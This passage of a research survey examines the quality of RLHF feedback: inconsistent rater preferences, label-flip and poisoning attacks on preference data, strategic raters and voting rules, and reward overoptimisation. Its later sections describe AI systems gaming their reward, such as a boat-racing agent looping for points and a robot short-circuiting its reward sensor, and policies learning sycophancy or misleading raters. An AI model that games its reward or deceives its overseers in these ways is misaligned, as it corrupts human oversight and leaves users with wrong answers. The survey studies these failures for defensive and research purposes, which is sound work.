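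Wording alone can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the cautious programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group read that 400 people would die under the cautious programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

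### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They sort raters' answers into four kinds, which call for different treatment:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The answer changes when the rater sees the same item again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
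| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task, such as a misread scale | The answer makes no sense for the item, or depends on the order | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | The answer survives repetition and rewording | Train on it |

To test consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the responses, or checking whether a rater takes a coherent position across related items. These tests don't cleanly separate the four kinds. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce exactly the same answers. They tell the two apart mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item.

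### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM

In most preference datasets, no rater sees the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that allow some comparison. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people talked to chatbots and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical responses to the same message differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that wasn't fully formed. One participant wrote "Hello" and scored the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 and 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

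These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis left out everyone who scored a repeated item consistently. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but this is partly a result of the classification method, which took the type of content into account.

The repeated scores may come from the same occasion. From the second message of a PRISM conversation onward, participants saw two responses from the same chatbot side by side, and a chatbot can produce the same text twice. Several of the repeated messages, such as thanks for investment advice, make sense only in the middle of a conversation, so both scores probably came from one screen. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which would happen if the sliders started in the middle and the participant moved only one. In that case,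 these scores would result from the form's design and reveal little about whether the participant had a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, far above the 20% they report for the dataset as a whole. The 56% figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, where the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the pairs are loosely similar or identical. Many of these pairs may be different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

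### Rewording a harmful request

The second dataset gives better evidence. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that in three of them, both prompts made the same request in different words. For those three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

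The other four pairs each contained one prompt that should score higher, such as a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 8% of cases, raters scored the wrong prompt higher by more than 15 points.

The 17% is good evidence that wording affects harm ratings, though it rests on three pairs and one researcher's view that they were equivalent. Large differences were also much more common on the two technical pairs (22% and 24%) than on a pair about bank executives' education (5%), so some raters may not have understood the technical language. The paper's higher figure of 36% for PluriHarms is misleading because it counts every gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent, including roughly 100 cases in which the rater correctly scored the more harmful prompt higher.

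### How many labels changed?

To test whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for the whole dataset, in which nobody rated a prompt twice. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of the same number of that rater's scores, drawn at random).

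A ratio near 1 between the variation in a rater's scores within a theme and the variation across all themes can be read as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the scores vary as much within the theme as they do overall.

They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract presents the full gap between the halves as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

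The abstract also reports that filtering changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. To get this figure, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the two combined (28 of 150). If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

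Even 11% is probably higher than the figure would be in an ordinary dataset. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A small shift in the average can easily push such prompts across the threshold.

### Does the filter remove a point of view?

A high inconsistency ratio doesn't show that a rater lacks preferences. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One rater finds the whole subject alarming and scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100. Another judges each request on its details and scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of five scores have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, the first has a ratio of about 0.02 and the second has a ratio of 1. The filter would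 keep the first rater and might remove the second, even though the second put the prompts in a sensible order.

A rater's inconsistency ratio correlates at −0.65 with their average harm score, so the filter mostly removes permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward permissiveness in unstable judgements. But the same correlation would appear if permissive people judged requests case by case while strict people objected to whole subjects. In that case, the filter would discard a legitimate view about what counts as harmful.

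Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the ratio, which suggests that the filter doesn't target a particular demographic group. This is only partly reassuring, because such traits also poorly predict people's views about harm. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, but the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits included.

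A better check would be whether some of a rater's scores predict the rest. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one rater's scores on 100 prompts, its predictions for the remaining 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Individual scores therefore contain some stable information, though part of it may be how high or low a person tends to score. Running this test separately on the raters the filter removes would help show whether they have coherent views.

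Repeating items would test stability more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, at least 20 items apart and preferably in different sessions. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend giving raters an "unsure" option. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

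### Is an unstable answer a weak preference?

Random-utility theory, which follows Thurstone in treating each choice as a fixed value plus random error, offers a reply to much of this. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the theory treats this as a weak preference for A, with a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference is often defensible. Someone who sometimes values a balanced answer about a celebrity and sometimes finds it evasive has two real considerations, and the 75% reflects how often one outweighs the other.

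Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested how far this idea can explain the reversals with bets. They had 101 people choose repeatedly between a 70% chance of £15, a 30% chance of £40 and various certain sums. They estimated each bet's value to a person as the certain sum at which that person would choose the bet half the time. These values clearly contradicted the person's direct choices between the two bets in only 10 cases. But when people stated the values directly, the usual reversals returned strongly. Random utility therefore describes the choices well, but the same utilities can't explain the stated values.

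The reply also fails when answers depend on a feature that the system shouldn't learn. Suppose 60 of the hundred raters pick whichever response they see first, 10 prefer A and 30 prefer B. If A always appears first, it wins 70 to 30, and the learner infers a modest preference for A, even though three quarters of the raters who have a preference favour B. If B always appears first, it wins 90 to 10.

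A richer model can correct for order effects if the developer varies which option appears first. Let b be the advantage of appearing first, so that A wins with probability σ(gap + b) when it is first and σ(gap − b) when it is second. If A wins 85% of the time when it is first and 55% when it is second, the gap is 0.97 and b is 0.77. The learner can then keep the gap and discard b.

Wording is harder to correct for, because a prompt can be worded in countless ways and the developer has to know which differences are irrelevant. The kind of question is harder still. Asking people to choose between bets and asking them to price each bet are both reasonable, and neither gives a neutral answer that could be used to measure the other's bias. A developer who collects both comparisons and ratings could face the same problem and would have to decide which to trust.

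Non-attitudes can also be mistaken for indifference. Someone who flips a coin and someone who thinks two responses are equally good both choose A half the time. The inferred difference in value between the responses is zero in both cases, although only the second person has judged them.

### Different meanings of "helpful"

Some raters are fully consistent but interpret the same question differently. Suppose a student tells a chatbot about failing an exam. Response A explains how to retake it, and response B offers comfort. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks A, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks B. Each would make the same choice next month. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

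These two raters might agree about what the student needs. To find out, the developer could ask separately which response is more informative, which is more comforting and which the student should receive. If the raters agree on all three, they disagreed only about what the word meant, and the developer should rewrite the question. If they agree on the first two but not the third, they value different things, and the methods for handling real disagreement apply. Researchers can also interview raters about how they understood the criteria, or look for questions on which groups differ even though their members otherwise answer alike.

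The distinction between interpretations and values isn't always clear. Someone may take "helpful" to mean supportive because they think a good assistant should offer support, so their interpretation already expresses a value. A precise definition would make the answers easier to compare, but it would also partly decide in advance what counts as a good response. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. This lets people apply their own standards, but makes it harder to tell whether their answers differ because their standards differ or because they read the question differently.

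### Are preferences the right target?

Better questions would help developers measure preferences, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target even when people have them. A ranking of A over B leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may both prefer a blunt response, one because it is honest and the other because it humiliates somebody. A reward function also places every option on a single scale, but some values may have no common measure. A person torn between honesty and kindness may think neither a blunt answer nor a gentle one is better, without thinking they are equally good. Preferences can also be consistent but cruel, so consistency alone doesn't make them a suitable guide for an AI system.

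Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A tutoring system, for example, would aim to meet the standards of good teaching even when a student would rather be given the answers. This fits the evidence on constructed preferences fairly well, because people who take a few seconds to invent a preference between two paragraphs may still be able to discuss, over several days, what a tutor owes a student.

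Agreeing on standards would still require asking people questions, and the answers could have the same faults. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They also suspect that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" would get different levels of support. Discussion gives people a chance to notice such inconsistencies, but it doesn't guarantee agreement.

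## What can be guaranteed if some raters are hostile or strategic?

Unlike the raters considered so far, hostile and strategic raters answer falsely to bring about a particular result. A hostile rater wants to damage the system, while a strategic rater wants to get a system closer to what they prefer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites research showing that attackers can steer a model toward behaviour of their choice by reversing labels or adding poisoned comparisons.

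Theorists model hostile raters as an adversary who can alter a limited number of answers and makes the most damaging changes possible. For strategic raters, they ask whether a rater would gain by lying.

### Counting the altered answers

Formal analyses limit an adversary in two standard ways. In the first, the adversary inspects the finished dataset and can alter any records, up to a share η of the total. In the second, the adversary can reverse up to C answers as they come in during learning.

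Suppose an adversary altered at most 10 of the 100 answers in the running example. The honest count for A could be as low as 60, if they changed ten answers from B to A, or as high as 80, if they changed ten from A to B. The gap inferred from the honest answers could therefore be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.39. With τ = 0.5 and a neutral reference policy, the lowest gap makes A 2.25 times as likely as B, and the highest makes it 16 times as likely. If the adversary could have altered more than 20 answers, the majority of honest answers might have favored B.

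If 70% of answers favour A and answers are flipped at random at a rate of 10%, the estimated honest share for A is 75%, because the average effect of the flips is known. If an adversary can instead alter up to 10% of the answers in either direction, the honest share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Collecting a million answers wouldn't narrow this range if the adversary could still alter 10% of them.

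A learner can do better when many comparisons depend on the same few features, because a false answer about one pair may contradict honest answers about similar pairs. Most of the methods below rely on this.

### A fixed dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual likelihood with a trimmed one. The goal is to find the reward function and the subset of records, a share 1 − η of the total, that together give the highest likelihood. The algorithm fits a reward function, sets aside the share η of records that are least probable under it, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because the adversary can alter the responses as well as the labels, the algorithm filters out records with unusual features before fitting.

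Trimming can also remove honest answers. On the single pair in the running example, with η = 0.1, the best-fitting subset leaves out ten of the records for B. The remaining 70-to-20 split gives a gap of 1.25 instead of 0.85, even if nobody tampered with any records.

Some false answers will remain after the trimming, so a range of reward functions is still plausible. When the data cover only some kinds of behaviour, Mandal and colleagues choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable function in this range.

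The guarantee from Mandal and colleagues depends on what the comparisons cover. If the comparisons vary in every feature that affects reward, the policy's loss is at most roughly proportional to η. Two weaker conditions require good coverage only of what a good policy would do. Under one, the bound grows with √η, and under the other, with the fourth root of η. At η = 1%, these three rates give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. More data reduces ordinary sampling error but not these terms. Mandal and colleagues simulated the method only in a grid world and leave its effect on language models to future work.

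### Answers that arrive one at a time

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that chooses its own questions. In each of T rounds, it receives a prompt, picks two responses and asks which is better. The adversary sees the pair and the honest answer, then decides whether to reverse it. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by picking those responses instead of the best available one. With d features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of their algorithm is at most

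d√T + dC.

The first term is due to learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is due to corruption. Over a million comparisons, √T is 1,000. If the adversary reverses 1% of the answers, C is 10,000, so the corruption term is ten times as large as the first. The two terms are equal if the adversary reverses 0.1% of the answers.

If the adversary reverses a constant share of the answers, the bound on average regret per round never falls below the order of d times that share, however long training lasts. That can make the bound useless for large models. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that regret is at most 4 per round and 4 million over a million rounds. With d = 1,000 features and 1% corruption, the corruption term alone is 10 million.

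The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to answers about unfamiliar comparisons. If thousands of earlier answers show how people feel about bullet points, one more false answer on the subject does little. If a comparison is the learner's first evidence about jokes, a false answer could reverse its conclusion. The algorithm therefore calculates an uncertainty u for each comparison, based on how much the earlier comparisons reveal about the same features, and sets

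weight = min(1, m/u).

No answer can then have an influence greater than m, so C false answers can shift the estimate by at most mC. Di and colleagues set m to about √d/C, which limits the total shift to about √d, no larger than the ordinary sampling error. For example, with 100 features and 100 false answers, m is 0.1. A comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.2, and one with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight. The weight doesn't depend on the answer, so the adversary can't raise it by lying. But the learner also learns more slowly from honest answers about unfamiliar things, which is why the dC term appears.

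Both terms also contain a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to choices. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so allowing gaps of up to 5 multiplies the bound by about 150. A second algorithm, designed for the logistic curve, removes this factor from the √T term but not the corruption term. The adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where a small change in the share of answers greatly changes the inferred gap.

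Di and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which means no algorithm can improve on either term for every possible curve. Their proof uses a curve with the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't rule out a better algorithm for the logistic case.

The learner has to know or guess C. If the guess is at least as large as the true number, the bound holds with the guess in place of C. If the guess is too small, there is no guarantee and regret may grow in proportion to T. A sensible default is to guess √T, or 1,000 false answers in a million, because this leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

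### When the worst outcomes matter most

A developer may care more about a system's worst outcomes than about its average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure performance by the average reward among the worst share ρ of outcomes. They use the same kind of weighting as Di and colleagues, and the main terms of their bound are

d√(T/ρ) + dC/ρ.

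If ρ is 5%, the term for honest noise grows by a factor of about 4.5 and the term for corruption by a factor of 20. With a million comparisons and 1% corruption, the corruption term is then about 45 times the noise term, instead of ten times. Averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes can give each of them 20 times its ordinary weight, so a false answer that distorts the reward for those outcomes can do 20 times the damage.

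In simulations with 20 of 6,000 answers reversed and ρ = 0.2, regret averaged about 2,600 to 2,700 with the weighting and 5,400 to 5,500 without it. Ni and Lai also found that a method that ignored corruption could have lower regret than the robust methods, because it used a narrower range of reward functions. With 80 reversed answers, however, that range excluded the true reward function at some point in every trial. The robust method may therefore have higher regret under ordinary attacks, but it protects against the worst possible one.

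### Removing the most influential pairs

Yang and colleagues adapt DPO to a fixed dataset in which an adversary may have reversed up to C labels. If a record pushes the policy toward the recorded winner with a weight of 0.2, reversing the label pushes it the other way with a weight of 0.8. The two weights always add up to 1, so for a log-linear policy, the effect of a reversal on each training step depends only on how different the two responses' features are. The learner can therefore rank every pair by potential damage before training, without knowing which labels are false.

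One version of their method removes the C pairs that could do the most damage, and another gives those pairs less weight. The method works best when a few pairs are much more influential than the rest. If 100 pairs are equally influential and the adversary has reversed the labels on 30, removing 30 pairs could leave all the false labels among the remaining 70, which would raise their share from 30% to 43%.

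The experiments show the same dependence. Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of 160,000 training labels from a dataset of Reddit users' preferences, then measured how far the resulting policy was from the one that plain DPO learns from the original labels. When they reversed the most influential pairs, removal cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, but this case is nearly ideal because the attacker chose exactly the pairs that the method removes. When the attacker chose labels to steer the policy toward a target, removal cut the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. In both cases, removal was combined with an extra penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. These main experiments used a simple policy that scored fixed text features, so the results may not carry over to a full language model.

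### What the bounds assume about honest answers

Mandal, Di, Ni and their colleagues all assume that the unaltered answers come from one true reward function, with a known curve such as the logistic turning rewards into choice probabilities. Honest raters can therefore make noisy choices, but they must all want the same things. These researchers also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

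If the thirty raters who chose B have different values from the other seventy, these models can represent them only as noise or corruption. Treating them as corruption means setting η to 0.3, which is too large for a useful guarantee, and trimming would then discard all thirty.

The guarantee from Yang and colleagues doesn't need this assumption. Their robust method keeps the policy close to the one DPO would have learned from the unaltered labels, whatever those labels reflect. If the honest raters were confused or divided, DPO's policy may be poor, and the robust method's policy will be close to it.

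### When lying pays

If a system chooses between two responses by majority vote, no rater can gain by lying, because voting for the response they like less never helps the one they prefer. With three responses, a rater can sometimes gain by lying.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, so B wins with 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If the 60% falsely rank B last, they still choose A whenever it appears, but they choose C over B.

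| Response | Borda count if all are honest | If the 60% rank B last | If the 40% also rank C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A now wins, as the liars wanted. Not all of them need to lie, because B falls below A once more than 20% of all raters do. The last column shows what happens if the 40% on the other side respond by falsely ranking C above B. C then wins, which they prefer to A winning. The system therefore produces a response that is nobody's first choice and that most raters honestly consider the worst.

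This kind of lying would be hard to detect. The raters answer only one of the three comparisons falsely, and they would answer it the same way every time, so they would pass a consistency test. A planted question can't expose them either, because there is no correct answer to whether they prefer B to C.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. It includes users and people hired to attack the system among those who might want to steer it. A crowdworker judging summaries for pay probably has little reason to try, but someone rating answers about abortion or a disputed border may have much more.

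### Why a better voting rule isn't enough

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result, by their own values, by answering falsely. The Borda count is not strategyproof, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers already use a different rule, because they replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, A wins both of its contests, so the 60% have no need to lie.

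But this rule must fail in some other example. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that someone will sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, if any ranking is allowed, at least three options can win, and no one person always decides the outcome. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one person's ranking matters or only two options can win.

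Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases get at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value a compromise response at 0.99. The compromise gives an average of 0.99, while picking a random rater's favourite gives 0.01. A method that relied on reported strength of preference could find the compromise, but it would give raters a reason to exaggerate.

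Existing methods that use reported preference strength are vulnerable to this. One such method chooses the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest expected reward. In the earlier example, A was worth 1 to one group and B was worth 4 to the other, so the policy produced A 80% of the time. If the second group pretends that B is worth only 1, it appears worse off, and the policy produces B 50% of the time instead of 20%.

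Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one liar can ruin a method that averages the raters' reward functions. The liar pretends to care enormously about a feature that nobody cares about but that is common in the liar's favourite response. In the worst case, the average reward falls almost to zero. The proof doesn't show how often real raters would try this.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward function for each rater and taking the median weight on each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on humour are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 100, the average rises to 22 but the median is still 3.

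Taking medians feature by feature avoids the impossibility theorem only if the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, for example by making its responses funnier without making them longer. Features of real text often go together, so this assumption will be at best roughly true.

Each reward function is also an estimate, and estimation errors can create small openings for a liar. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. If each rater gives n comparisons, lying gains a rater at most an amount of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. If the raters are honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount of order

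√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

again with a coverage factor on the second term.

The second term grows with the number of raters, k. It shrinks to the size of the first only if each rater gives about k³ comparisons, ignoring constants and coverage. That is 1,000 comparisons each for 10 raters and a million each for 100, while the median participant in PRISM gave 19. The method may work better than its bound, but the proof guarantees little at realistic dataset sizes.

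The first term relies on the median approaching the average as more raters join, which doesn't happen if preferences are lopsided. If 70 raters each gain 1 from A and 30 each lose 4, the average is −0.5 but the median is +1, and adding raters in the same proportions changes neither. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how much raters care, even when they report it truthfully.

### Votes, lotteries and payments

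Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof. They show that under every such rule, the other raters' answers determine a menu of model behaviours for each rater, and the rule picks the one that rater says they like best. Since raters can't change their own menus, lying can't get them a behaviour they like better.

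One such rule treats each choice the deployed system will face as a separate vote between two responses. It counts which response each rater prefers, but not how strongly, so nobody gains by exaggerating. In the running example, A wins because seventy raters prefer it, even if the other thirty would lose far more than the seventy gain.

Another rule picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. In the running example, it produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. With the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, it produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's answers matter only when that rater is picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the rule's expected effect on everyone's welfare, so developers wouldn't need to train one model per rater. The rule seems fair, but it gives up compromises that everyone would accept, as in the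 example with 100 favourites.

Another approach is to use payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes rules that charge participants for the effect their reports have on others, and scoring systems that pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The scoring systems can encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments could work well for crowdworkers who mainly want the money, but a rater who cares strongly about the outcome may give up a few cents to influence it.

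### Honest raters who make the same mistake

Suppose the seventy raters who chose A believed a false claim in it, and only thirty raters would have chosen A had they known the claim was false. Nobody altered a label, so η and C are both zero and the corruption bounds are at their tightest. But the bounds guarantee only that the learner will approximately recover the reward function that best explains the honest answers. That function scores A 0.85 higher than B, so the system produces the wrong response even though the learner has met the guarantee.

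Treating the mistakes as corruption doesn't help. The falsehood changed forty answers, so η would have to be 0.4. A 70/30 tally could then come from anywhere between 30 and 100 honest answers for A, so the learner can't tell which response is better. Trimming would make matters worse, because it removes the records that fit the majority's pattern least well, and those come from the raters who weren't fooled.

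A small limit on the amount of corrupted feedback is plausible when each false answer takes an attacker some effort. Mistakes that raters share have no such limit, since one persuasive falsehood can mislead a million raters as easily as seventy. Honest errors can also lean in one direction even when nobody has spread a falsehood, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect happens with harm ratings.

Strategyproof methods don't help either, because the misled raters already report what they sincerely prefer. If most raters are misled, the median rater is too. A hostile person could exploit this by putting a falsehood in a response, without changing any labels, and a system trained to win raters' approval could learn to produce falsehoods by itself.

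## What if the system being trained shapes the feedback?

Training can teach a system to mislead raters even when nobody intends it. The policy produces varied responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, whether they are good or raters overrate them. If confident guesses fool raters, the policy will guess confidently more often, and raters will make more mistakes than at the start.

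When the system being trained shapes the feedback, the error rate depends on the policy. Training in effect searches for the responses that cause errors, and a more thorough search finds more of them. Random flips are a different problem because they occur at some rate whatever the policy does, and a learner with enough data can average them out.

### How a rare flaw becomes common

Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt are all equally good, but 1% of them have some feature that makes them look one unit better than they are. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales. With τ = 0.2, the overrated responses gain a factor of exp(5), or about 148, over the others. Their new share is

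(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60%.

With τ = 1 the share would be only 2.7%, and with τ = 0.1 it would be 99.6%.

A developer who tested the scores before training would probably miss this, because the scores are too high by an average of only 0.01 on the reference policy's responses, compared with 0.6 on the trained policy's. The flawed responses can spread even if they are worse than the others. If they are half a unit worse but their scores are one unit too high, their share rises from 1% to 11%, and training lowers the average quality.

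Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule for any feature of a response. Let p be the share of reference responses that have the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/τ) among those responses, and m₀ the average among the rest. Their result implies that the optimal policy's share is

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀),

so the feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

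Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the typical score. Suppose half the responses to a prompt agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 0. Among the agreeing responses, 99% score −0.5 and 1% score 2. With τ = 1, training reduces the share that agree from 50% to 40%, so a developer who tried this weaker optimisation first would see the problem improving. With τ = 0.2, training raises the share to more than 99%, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing responses that score 2.

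The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Some developers draw N responses from a model and use the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. If 1% of responses look better than all the others, best-of-100 picks one of them 63% of the time.

### Overoptimisation

A response can score too highly because the reward model mispredicts what raters would say about it or because the raters themselves misjudge it. Researchers measured the effect of reward-model errors first.

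In 2022, Gao and colleagues, whose "gold" reward model stood in for the raters, found that as a policy trained on an imperfect copy moved away from the reference policy, its true reward rose at first and then fell. They named this decline overoptimisation and found it with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward roughly followed

d × (a − b × log d),

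where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. On this curve, the gain peaks at some distance and disappears completely at about 2.7 times that distance.

The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the tendency to write longer responses didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

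More comparisons do help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models training as a choice among many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M))),

assuming that every response is a possible answer to every prompt. A thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only 38%. The paper concludes that K should grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

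The proof treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so they could do better than the bound. But the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern also closely fitted experiments with real language models. In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the learners had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

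In these simulations, the labels come from the same reward that defines success, so collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses can correct the reward model. But if raters overrate a response, new comparisons will repeat the mistake.

### When the reward signal is wrong in some places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that can seek out errors in its own reward. In one of its examples, a program trained to play a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In another, an imagined household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

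In their model, each situation s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent instead observes C(s, R(s)), where the corruption function C can distort the reward differently in each situation. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can have a worst-case loss of less than half the largest possible.

The proof pairs each world, where the true reward is R(s), with one where the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false and it should bake cakes, or the reward for baking is false.

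This result allows any corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also consider a much easier problem, in which only a few situations are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. In the worst case, an agent that maximises the observed reward still loses nearly all the reward it could have had. With 100 risky situations, of which at most two are corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observations only as evidence of the true reward can do just as badly, because after exploring it settles in the situation that looks best, which can be corrupt.

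Optimising less can help. If 50 situations look good and at most two are corrupt, an agent that picks one at random ends up in a corrupt situation at most 4% of the time. This works only when good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up trying to find the best one.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

For an AI agent, the most likely source of corrupted feedback is probably the rater's limited view of what the agent did. The agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the rater sees only a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some observations of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the total reward expected under that belief.

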